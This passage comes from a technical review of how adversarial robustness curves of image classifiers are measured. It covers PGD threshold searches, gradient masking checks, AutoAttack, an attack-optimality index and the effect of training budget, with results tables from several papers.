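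1. If the model misclassifies the unchanged input, record a threshold of 0 and stop.
2. Run PGD at ε = 1/255, with the step size in proportion to ε.
3. If the attack fails, double ε and run it again. If it succeeds, halve ε and run it again. Continue until there is one budget at which it failed and a larger one at which it succeeded.
4. Run PGD at the midpoint of these two budgets. A success replaces the upper budget, and a failure replaces the lower one.
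5. Repeat step 4 until the ten runs are used up, then record the upper budget as the threshold. If no run succeeded, record that the threshold is unknown.
6. After treating every input this way, calculate R(ε) as the share of inputs with a recorded threshold of at most ε.

For example, if PGD succeeds on an input from 5.3/255 upwards, the runs at 1, 2 and 4 (in units of 1/255) fail and the run at 8 succeeds. The search then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and records 5.3125. The same number of runs, ten, on a grid with a spacing of 2/255 would show only that the threshold was between 4/255 and 6/255.

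The search assumes that PGD succeeds at every budget above the threshold, which isn't always true. If PGD happened to fail at 6/255 on an input with a lower threshold, the search would move to larger budgets and record a threshold that is too large. The recorded value is still an upper bound on the margin, because PGD succeeded at that budget. The resulting curve also can't fall as the budget grows, because each input has only one threshold.

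Restarts can make the measured curve less accurate if the search has a fixed amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per input, enough for ten runs of 100 steps. One software library ran APGD with five random starts, while the original code used one. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the library's version scored 26% for closeness to the best known curve, against 90.9% for the original. The restarts had used up the queries on the first perturbation budgets, before the search could try smaller ones.

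A minimum-norm attack changes the budget during a single run. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD to do this. Their version starts with a budget equal to the estimated distance to the decision boundary, which it calculates from the gradient, much as the linear margin formula does. Whenever the model makes an error, the attack shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it expands the budget. The step size changes in proportion to the budget, and the adjustments become smaller during the run.

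Searching with a fixed-budget attack can be just as accurate as using a minimum-norm attack. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, APGD averaged 97.5% on the same score, BIM 94.6% and the best minimum-norm attack 90.8%. On four ImageNet models, that minimum-norm attack scored 98.2% and BIM 98%. Choosing between the two approaches is therefore mostly a matter of convenience, at least under ℓ∞.

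### Computation and sample size

A sweep over 10 budgets, with 20 steps and 5 restarts at each, takes 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 gradient computations per input, or a million for 1,000 inputs. A search that runs PGD ten times per input, with the same steps and restarts, takes as many.

The time this takes depends on the network and the attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 100-step cross-entropy attack on the CIFAR-10 network took about 272 seconds on one H100 processor, so 1,000 steps would take about 45 minutes. On their larger CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps took 1,370 seconds, so 1,000 would take nearly four hours. The targeted attack on the smaller network took 1,938 seconds, about seven times as long as the untargeted one.

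Only inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout need every run. If the grid starts with the smallest budget, an input needs no further attacks once PGD has fooled the model on it, because the envelope counts it as an error at that budget and all larger ones. AutoAttack also stops attacking an input once an attack succeeds. Scionis and colleagues report that under ℓ∞ it used 192 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 model that kept no correct answers, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%.

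Early results can sometimes save computation too. More queries can lower a curve of robust accuracy but never raise it, because errors already found still count. Scionis and colleagues compared a new model, measured with 4,000 queries per image, with an established one measured with 12,000. The new model's curve was already lower at every budget, so they rejected it without running the other 8,000. This is a sensible rule for choosing models, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, since more queries might also have lowered the established model's curve.

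A curve measured on a finite sample also has sampling error. If the measured robust error is p on n inputs, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50% and n = 1,000 this is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3 points. With 10,000 inputs the interval is ±1 point, and with 100 it is ±10. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet, so their ImageNet curves are about three times as uncertain. Running PGD with more steps or restarts doesn't reduce this error. The points on one curve also tend to be wrong in the same direction, because they come from the same inputs. For example, a sample with unusually many easy images makes the model look too robust at most budgets.

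Models should be compared on the same inputs, because this makes the estimated difference between them more precise. Suppose that PGD finds a robust error of 50% for one model and 52% for another, each on 1,000 inputs. If the samples are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4.4 points, which is too wide to tell which model is more robust. If the inputs are the same, and PGD fools only the second model on 60 of them and only the first on 40, the interval shrinks to about ±2 points. The other 900 inputs have the same result for both models, so they don't contribute to the difference.

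Scionis and colleagues used fixed sets of 1,000 images. Cinà and colleagues stored each result under a hash, a short code computed from the image, so later researchers can match results image by image without sharing the images.

### A sweep on an adversarially trained network

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published measurements of most of the curve. They trained a ResNet-34 on each of two data sets, using ten-step PGD at 8/255, then attacked both networks at six budgets with PGD and their own attack, SDM. SDM first lowers the probability of the true class, then concentrates on raising that of the most likely wrong class.

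| ε (ℓ∞) | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, SDM | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.53% | 33.21% | 59.08% | 62.87% |
| 8/255 | 56.55% | 58.79% | 77.23% | 80.63% |
| 12/255 | 78.79% | 80.16% | 89.59% | 91.46% |
| 16/255 | 92.12% | 92.63% | 95.45% | 96.40% |
| 20/255 | 97.78% | 97.92% | 98.25% | 98.59% |
| 24/255 | 99.43% | 99.46% | 99.30% | 99.44% |

Liu and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures appear to include inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. In a similar table for ImageNet models, the "success rate" with no attack is between 21% and 49%. The figures are therefore best read as robust error, R(ε). Without a measurement at ε = 0, they can't be converted to the share of correct predictions that PGD made wrong.

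The missing start also hides part of the curve's shape. On CIFAR-10, the error under PGD rises by 6.3 points per 1/255 between the first two budgets, then by 5.6, 3.3, 1.4 and 0.4. The first interval is the steepest, so the most common margins may be anywhere from less than 4/255 to just below 8/255. Testing two or three smaller budgets would show where they are. The upper end of the grid is well chosen, since fewer than 1% of the inputs are still classified correctly at 24/255.

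The choice of attack matters most at the smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10, SDM finds 2.2 points more error than PGD at 8/255 but only 0.03 points more at 24/255, where PGD already succeeds on almost every image. In Liu and colleagues' results, APGD did slightly better than SDM on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards, with 92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255. This contradicts their statement that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget. The strongest attack at the usual 8/255 may therefore not be the best choice for the whole curve.

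### Two meanings of attack strength

A "stronger attack" can mean one with a larger budget or one that searches more effectively within the same budget. A larger budget allows new perturbations, so the true error can rise. More steps, more restarts or a better loss don't change the true error, but they bring the measured error closer to it.

Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve for the latter kind of strength. It holds the budget fixed, at 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They use it to compare defences as well as attacks. They consider a model that loses all its accuracy only after 100 steps more resistant than one that loses it after 10, even though both end up with zero worst-case accuracy. The difference matters if the attacker can send only a limited number of queries to somebody else's system, but much less if the attacker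 has the model and can easily compute 90 more gradients. It does not affect R(ε).

The second curve's main use in measuring R(ε) is to check whether the attack has had enough steps. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, the error under SDM was 56.87% with 10 steps, 58.34% with 20, 58.65% with 50 and 58.79% with 500. The last 450 steps added only 0.14 percentage points, so 50 steps would be enough for most purposes.

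However, a flat second curve doesn't prove that the attack has found every error. On the same network at the same budget, PGD reached 56.55% with 500 steps, less than SDM reached with 10. Extra steps can't make up for a loss that directs the attack toward the wrong inputs.

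## How can a failed attack be told from a robust model?

A low robustness curve can mean that the model's margins are large or that the attack missed perturbations that would have worked. The curve alone can't show which, because any attack gives only a lower bound on R(ε). Certification methods give an upper bound by proving that, for certain inputs, no perturbation within ε changes the model's answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) notes that these bounds are often far too pessimistic, especially for models not trained for certification.

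Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

### Gradient masking

PGD depends on the gradient, so it can fail on a model with tiny margins if the gradient is useless. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a network's top two logits differ by 5 on some image. Multiplying all its logits by 100 changes no prediction or margin, so R(ε) stays the same. But the probability of the true class is now so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD never leaves its random starting point. A loss that ignores the scale of the logits, such as DLR, would make the attack work again.

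Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design inevitably masks gradients, an effect they called "obfuscated gradients". They identified three kinds of obfuscated gradients and found a way to overcome each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds each pixel value to a few levels, for example, the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the model normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that the rounding step leaves the image unchanged. This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
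- Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices each time they run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the chain.

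Nine defences from one 2018 conference were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy when tested on their own. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

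Masking can also develop unintentionally during training. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak adversarial training can defeat FGSM by turning the gradient near each image in an unhelpful direction. The harmful perturbations still exist, and another attack may find them.

### Checks that a working attack should pass

Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. proposed overlapping sets of checks. Most of these compare the measured curve with a property that must hold for any classifier.

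An attack must have failed if the measured robust accuracy is higher than the perturbation budget allows. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the model gives every image the same label.

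*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes signs of a failed attack in the original evaluation of a defence called AI-Guardian. The evaluation reported success rates below 30% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.0, twice the whole range of pixel values. In every plot, the success rate also fell at some points as the budget grew. A better attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.25.

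PGD should also find more errors than FGSM in the white-box setting, where both have full access to the model. It did so at every budget on the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues. If FGSM finds more, PGD is probably stuck or using a poor step size. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step on a single image, where it should move mostly in the attacker's favour.

If an attack has converged, more steps should not change the result, and the usual test is to double the number of steps. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues mention a case that needed a million. Larger budgets generally need more steps, so an attack that has converged at 8/255 may not have converged at 32/255.

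Finally, attacks without access to the gradient should not beat PGD. Athalye and colleagues apply this test even to random guessing, where 100,000 random points within the budget should not turn up an error that PGD missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient-free attack with a lower overall success rate can still fool the model on images where PGD failed. Those images are the ones to investigate.

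Failing one of these checks is much stronger evidence than passing them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that PGD could not bring the accuracy of the Adversarial Interpolation defence down to 0% even with no limit on the perturbation. The defence in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Its accuracy was 76.81% under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps. It fell steadily to 8.12% as the budget rose from 8/255 to 64/255, and reached 0% under an unbounded attack. Yet AutoAttack brought the accuracy at 8/255 down to 39.43%, so PGD had missed errors on at least 5.4% of the images.

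Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating it as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. The alternative is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, but people often do this badly when testing their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have broken them all.

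### A flat curve in medical imaging

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) reports white-box success rates that hardly rise with the budget. It tested attacks on seven classifiers, using four collections of medical images and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The success rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for the four convolutional networks (CNNs) and between 99.5% and 100% for the three vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

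Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is "decoupled" from the size of the perturbation. A sixteenfold increase in the budget barely changed the success rate. The correlation between success and the perturbation's ℓ2 size was 0.03 across all 3,500 combinations of models, attacks, data sets and budgets.

Saturation is a simpler explanation. Undefended networks tend to have very small margins, and the median for Dong and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 0.5/255. If most of the rise happens below 2/255, a grid that starts there shows only the plateau, where the correlation is close to zero however steep the curve was before it. The ViT results fit this explanation well.

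The CNN results don't fit it as well, because a saturated curve should be near 100% by 32/255. Much of the gap comes from averaging over seven attacks and four data sets. FGSM succeeded on 91.5% of inputs across both families of models, compared with at least 97.7% for PGD and the other iterative attacks on a single model. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that may each show several of 14 conditions, the CNN success rate was only 79.6%, which implies an average of about 98% on the other three data sets. The iterative attacks took only ten steps, so a longer run is needed before treating the CheXpert result as evidence of robustness.

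The clean error may matter even more. Curl and colleagues count every misclassified input as a success and don't report accuracy without an attack. They describe using networks pretrained on ImageNet with no further training on the medical images. A network that had never learned to distinguish nine equally common tissue types would be right about 11% of the time, so R(0) would already be about 89%. Most of the reported "successes" would then be mistakes the network makes without an attack. Six different attacks, when transferred from one model to another, all had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, which gives some support to this reading.

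Measurements at ε = 0 and at a few budgets below 2/255 would show how much of the plateau is clean error and how much is saturation. The existing results can't establish that attack success is generally independent of the budget. At most, they show that raising the budget above 2/255 gained the attacker little on these models.

### A slow decline against a randomised defence

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places four small trainable filters in front of a fixed image classifier and picks one at random each time the model runs. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so a perturbation computed through one filter is less likely to work through another.

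The table gives the robust accuracy of one such model, a ViT with 80.48% clean accuracy on ImageNet. In the first column of results, PGD used the gradient of the classifier alone, without the filters. In the other columns, it averaged the gradient over 5, 10 or 20 random draws at each step.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Filters ignored | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
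| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% | – | – | – |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | – | – | – |

Under the attack that ignores the filters, accuracy falls surprisingly slowly, with more than half the images still classified correctly at 20/255. Guesmi and Shafique rightly call these figures an upper bound on robustness. The bound is very loose, since accuracy at 8/255 is 50 points lower under the attack with 20 draws.

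Even that attack had not converged. At 8/255, going from 5 draws to 10 lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by another 6.3. If each further doubling lowered it by half as much as the one before, accuracy would settle at about 12%. Guesmi and Shafique's main comparison appears to use 5 draws. It reports 56.74% accuracy for this model at 4/255, 18 points more than the model kept against 20 draws.

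Guesmi and Shafique argue that the defence doesn't mask gradients. They found that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded and agreed with direct measurements of how the loss changes, and that the loss surface around an image was smooth. These are useful tests of whether the gradient is correct, but they don't show that a few draws are enough to estimate the average gradient. The plot of the loss surface averaged 128 draws at each point.

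### Why FGSM can beat PGD on another model

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which FGSM beat ten-step PGD at all eight budgets. The target was a malware detector that uses 30 numerical features of each file. At ε = 0.15, measured in standard deviations of each feature, the detector misclassified 52.9% of files under FGSM and 43.7% under PGD. Both figures include the 11.8% it misclassifies without an attack.

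In a white-box test, this would be a warning sign. But the detector is a random forest, which takes a vote among 200 decision trees. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Alevcan and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to imitate the forest, attacked the network, and then tested the altered files on the forest.

PGD beats FGSM only on the model whose loss it raises. Alevcan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the surrogate. Ten steps can exploit details of the network's decision boundary that the forest doesn't share, while a single step follows a cruder direction that may work against both models. This explanation is plausible because the network was a rough copy of the forest, with 74.0% accuracy on the test files against the forest's 88.2%.

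The size of the perturbations probably explains part of the difference too. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, but PGD may reverse direction and change some features by less than ε. PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter in ℓ2. At ε = 0.15, they were about as long as FGSM's would be at ε = 0.116. Interpolating between the published results gives an FGSM error of about 48% at that budget, which reduces FGSM's lead from 9 points to about 4 at equal length.

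Checking whether PGD beats FGSM on the neural network itself would test the overfitting explanation. Alevcan and colleagues write that both attacks succeed more often on the network as the budget grows. But they also give a "transferability score", the success rate on the forest divided by the rate on the network. Dividing the forest rates by these scores gives a rate of about 66% on the network for both attacks at every budget. These results contradict each other, so the overfitting explanation remains unproven.

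### AutoAttack

Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images, so a combination can find errors that neither finds alone. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack on this principle. It runs four attacks in turn at a single budget:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes
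3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes
4. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Its settings are the same for every model, so an evaluator cannot choose a bad step size. Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. For almost all the models they tested, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported.

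Square Attack also checks for gradient masking. On one model, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues reran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from the 18.50% measured with AutoAttack to 7.40%.

A fixed set of attacks can't suit every defence, so RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The rule against random choices would exclude DRIFT.

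### Measuring the gap to the best known attack

AutoAttack does not indicate how many errors it may have missed. Cinà and colleagues proposed measuring an attack against the best result from a large pool of attacks, and Scionis and colleagues extended the method to combinations of attacks. For each image x, every attack a in the pool returns dₐ(x), the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. The best known distance is the smallest of these:

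d\*(x) = min over a of dₐ(x)

The curve built from these distances is the attack frontier. At every budget, robust accuracy on this curve is no higher than under any single attack in the pool.

To compare one attack with the frontier, Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve of robust accuracy, ρₐ(ε), which they call AUREC, for area under the robustness evaluation curve:

AUREC(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_min

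Here ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. The Attack Optimality Index, or AOI, is then

AOI(a) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC(a)) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC(a\*))

where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy and a\* stands for the frontier. The product ρ(0) · ε_min is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded. The index is therefore the area that the attack removes, as a share of the area that the whole pool removes.

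Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9, ε_min is 0.1, the attack's area is 0.033 and the frontier's is 0.030. The index is then (0.090 − 0.033) / (0.090 − 0.030) = 0.95.

High values can be misleading, because ε_min depends on the single most robust image. If one image in 1,000 had a best known distance of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the attack also found that distance, the index in this example would rise to 0.98, even though the attack would be no better on the other 999 images.

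Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose combinations of attacks, then tested the combinations on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table compares AutoAttack with their largest combination, which uses up to 12,000 queries per image. Ties count in favour of the combination. A positive difference in the last column means the combination left robust accuracy lower than AutoAttack did.

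| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, combination | At least as good on AOI | At least as good at the usual budget | Mean difference at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The largest improvements are under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, at the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination, so AutoAttack overestimated the model's robustness by nearly five points.

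Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the combination at the usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It reduced accuracy further on eight of the 13 models and tied on four. The largest difference was 0.9 points, or nine of the 1,000 test images. AutoAttack has an advantage in this comparison because it uses all its queries at the budget being tested, while Scionis and colleagues chose their combination to do well over the whole curve.

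The whole-curve comparison relies on interpolation between AutoAttack's results at about ten budgets. Some of AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores differ from the combination's by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and interpolation error could explain part of those differences.

More basically, the index measures the distance to the pool's best result, not to the true curve. If every attack in the pool misses the same perturbations, the frontier misses them too, and an attack can score 100% on a model that is not robust at all. This is most likely with gradient masking, because the pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients or contain steps without a derivative. Gradient-free attacks could easily be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each image. Square Attack,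 for instance, found errors on one model that the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack had missed, so it could lower the frontier on similar models.

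## How does the budget used in training change the curve?

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each budget from 0 to 12/255, then attacked every network with 20-step PGD. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of these networks.

| Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
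|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 35.31% | 19.37% | 9.63% | 4.28% |
| 4/255 | 88.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 50.31% | 36.20% | 24.41% | 15.48% |
| 8/255 | 84.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 58.60% | 48.77% | 39.64% | 31.17% |
| 12/255 | 83.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 45.67% | 39.27% |

Each row of the table is a robustness curve, and the curves become flatter as the training budget grows. Between test budgets of 2/255 and 12/255, the network trained at 2/255 loses an average of 7.4 points of accuracy for each 1/255 increase, while the one trained at 12/255 loses 3.2. The flatter curve also starts lower. Compared with training at 4/255, training at 12/255 gives 8 points less accuracy at a test budget of 2/255 but 24 points more at a test budget of 12/255.

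These figures come from plain PGD alone, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The clean accuracies also need some caution, because the network trained with a budget of 12/255 loses 12.5 points of accuracy over the first 2/255 of attack budget but only about 6 or 7 over each later step of 2/255. Either an unusual number of test images lie very close to its decision boundary, or the clean figure comes from a different checkpoint.

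The table leaves out the network with ordinary training because it is a poor baseline: its clean accuracy, 85.58%, is lower than with a training budget of 2/255. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) provides a better baseline. Its ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 95.09% with ordinary training, and 93.09%, 91.11%, 88.51% and 84.07% with training budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. In these results, training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

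### Why robustness costs accuracy at small budgets

In a linear classifier, one choice can both flatten the curve and raise the error at zero budget. An example is the earlier pair of Gaussian classes with 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, plus one strong feature with means of 1.5 and −1.5. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1.

Without an attack, the best weights are proportional to the means. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε in effect reduces each mean by ε. The best weight for a feature with mean μ is therefore proportional to μ − ε, or zero if ε is at least μ. The table gives the robust error for the best weights at three training budgets.

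| Training budget | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 5.1% | 21.8% | 53.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 14.5% | 34.6% |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 11.5% |

At a training budget of 0.2, the classifier gives the weak features no weight. The curve is then almost flat, because the attacker can exploit only one feature instead of 101. Without the weak features, which carried a lot of information about the class, the classifier also makes about eleven times as many errors on clean inputs. Deep networks have no such formula for their best weights, but a similar loss of useful, fragile features would produce the pattern in the CIFAR-10 grid.

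### Training above the test budget

In the linear example, training at the test budget always gives the lowest error at that budget, because it chooses the weights that minimise that error. On CIFAR-10, however, Sridhar and colleagues got better results by training at a larger budget. For test budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255, the best training budgets were 4, 8 and 12/255, which beat training at the test budget by 1.2, 3.0 and 3.8 points.

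Sridhar and colleagues therefore recommend "overdesigning", which means training at increasing budgets above the expected attack budget until the validation error starts to rise, and keeping the last network before that point. The best training budget is not always well defined. For a test budget of 6/255, they give it as 11/255 in the text, 9/255 in the appendix and 10/255 in the table, but accuracy varies by only half a point between training budgets of 8/255 and 12/255. For a test budget of 8/255, the ResNet-18 did best at the largest training budget they tried, so its optimum may be higher still. A wider network, WideResNet-28-10, did best at 10/255.

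The difference from the linear example probably arises because real training sets are finite. Networks usually fit their training images better than new ones, so training at 4/255 may give margins of 4/255 on the training images but smaller ones on test images. A larger training budget makes up some of the shortfall.

Hou and Liu's results give overdesigning weaker support. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Test budgets of 1, 2 and 4/255 give 18 cases in which a larger training budget was available. Under 20-step PGD, training at the test budget worked best in 12 cases and training at a larger budget worked best in the other six. However, the training budgets double at each step above 1/255, so the results don't cover modest increases, such as training at 5/255 for attacks of 4/255,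 which might have done better.

Hou and Liu also ran AutoAttack on their CIFAR-10 networks, and in one case overdesigning helped more against AutoAttack than against PGD. At a test budget of 2/255, the wide networks trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 both had 81.9% accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack they had 77.5% and 79.1%, so the larger training budget was better by 1.6 points.

The opposite advice came from 2022 experiments with eight lower-compute training methods, most of which use one attack step per batch. For N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before its single step, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 improved accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 48.1% to 50.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.6% to 71.5%. With a training budget of 16/255, both accuracies were lower than with 8/255. The conclusion was that, when clean accuracy is also considered, every method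 does best with a training budget equal to the test budget.

The two sets of results agree more closely than the advice does. In both, a training budget of 1.5 times the test budget can raise robust accuracy by a few points. However, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points for Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18, compared with 9.1 points for N-FGSM. If some inputs are attacked at 8/255 and the rest are unaltered, the larger budget gives the ResNet-18 higher overall accuracy when more than 23% of inputs are attacked. For N-FGSM, the threshold is 81%. The 23% figure depends on the doubtful clean accuracy at 12/255 and may be too low.

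More recent one-step results also suggest that larger steps in training reduce clean accuracy much more than they improve robustness. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varied the largest step its training method could take while keeping the test budget at 8/255. Raising the limit from 16/255 to 20/255 improved accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.7% to 49.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 79.8% to 75.9%.

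For some of the methods that need less compute, training above the test budget can destroy robustness instead of increasing it. In the 2022 experiments, models trained using FGSM with a random start kept 46.1% accuracy under PGD when the training budget was 8/255, but 0% when it was 12/255.

### A bend near the training budget

The CIFAR-10 curves fall fairly smoothly past the training budget, but curves for simpler images can drop sharply there. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and another on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, then attacked both with 100-step PGD at a range of budgets. Accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3 on MNIST and declined more gradually on CIFAR-10.

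Mądry and colleagues looked for the cause in the MNIST network's weights and found that its first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixel values. They suggest that the thresholds fit the exact training budget. MNIST suits this strategy because nearly every pixel is close to 0 (paper) or 1 (ink). Suppose that a filter outputs max(0, x − 0.3) for a pixel value x. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 at most, so the output remains zero. The same attacker can lower an ink pixel only to 0.7, which still gives an output of 0.4, so the digit is preserved.

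With a budget of 0.35, the attacker can raise each blank pixel's output to 0.05 and reduce each ink pixel's output to 0.35. A digit has hundreds of blank pixels, so these small outputs can add up in the next layer. Pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs are not divided into two values like this, which probably explains why the CIFAR-10 curve has no sharp bend.

Thresholds can also make PGD miss adversarial examples, because the derivative of the filter is zero below the threshold. When Mądry and colleagues measured the same MNIST network under ℓ2, PGD found almost no adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5. A gradient-free attack showed that the network was much less robust. The PGD curve under ℓ2 therefore greatly overstated the network's robustness, and the ℓ∞ curve should be checked with a gradient-free attack too.

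The bend that Risse and colleagues saw at about 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may have a similar cause, although Fashion-MNIST contains many more shades of grey. Another example is a small experiment from August 2026 in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for which Durgule trained three versions of a compact network on Fashion-MNIST, one ordinarily and two adversarially. The attack was 20-step PGD with three restarts.

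| Training budget | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

With a training budget of 0.1, accuracy falls by 13 points as the attack budget rises from 0 to 0.1 and by 65 points from 0.1 to 0.2, so the curve is five times as steep beyond the training budget. Three measurements are too few to locate the bend exactly. With a training budget of 0.2, accuracy falls by 9 points and then by 7 over the same two intervals.

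Durgule's conclusion that robustness does not transfer across budgets holds in the table only for attacks larger than the training budget. Robustness transferred well to smaller attacks. Training at 0.2 gave better accuracy at 0.1 than training at 0.1 did and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points, which is another reason to train with a larger budget than the expected attacks.

The figures come from PGD alone, and another of Durgule's measurements is a reason to want a stronger test. Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with 0.2. Durgule suggests that the larger budget made the loss surface flatter. The lower similarity could also come from gradient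 masking, which can make the gradient change direction abruptly. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Catastrophic overfitting

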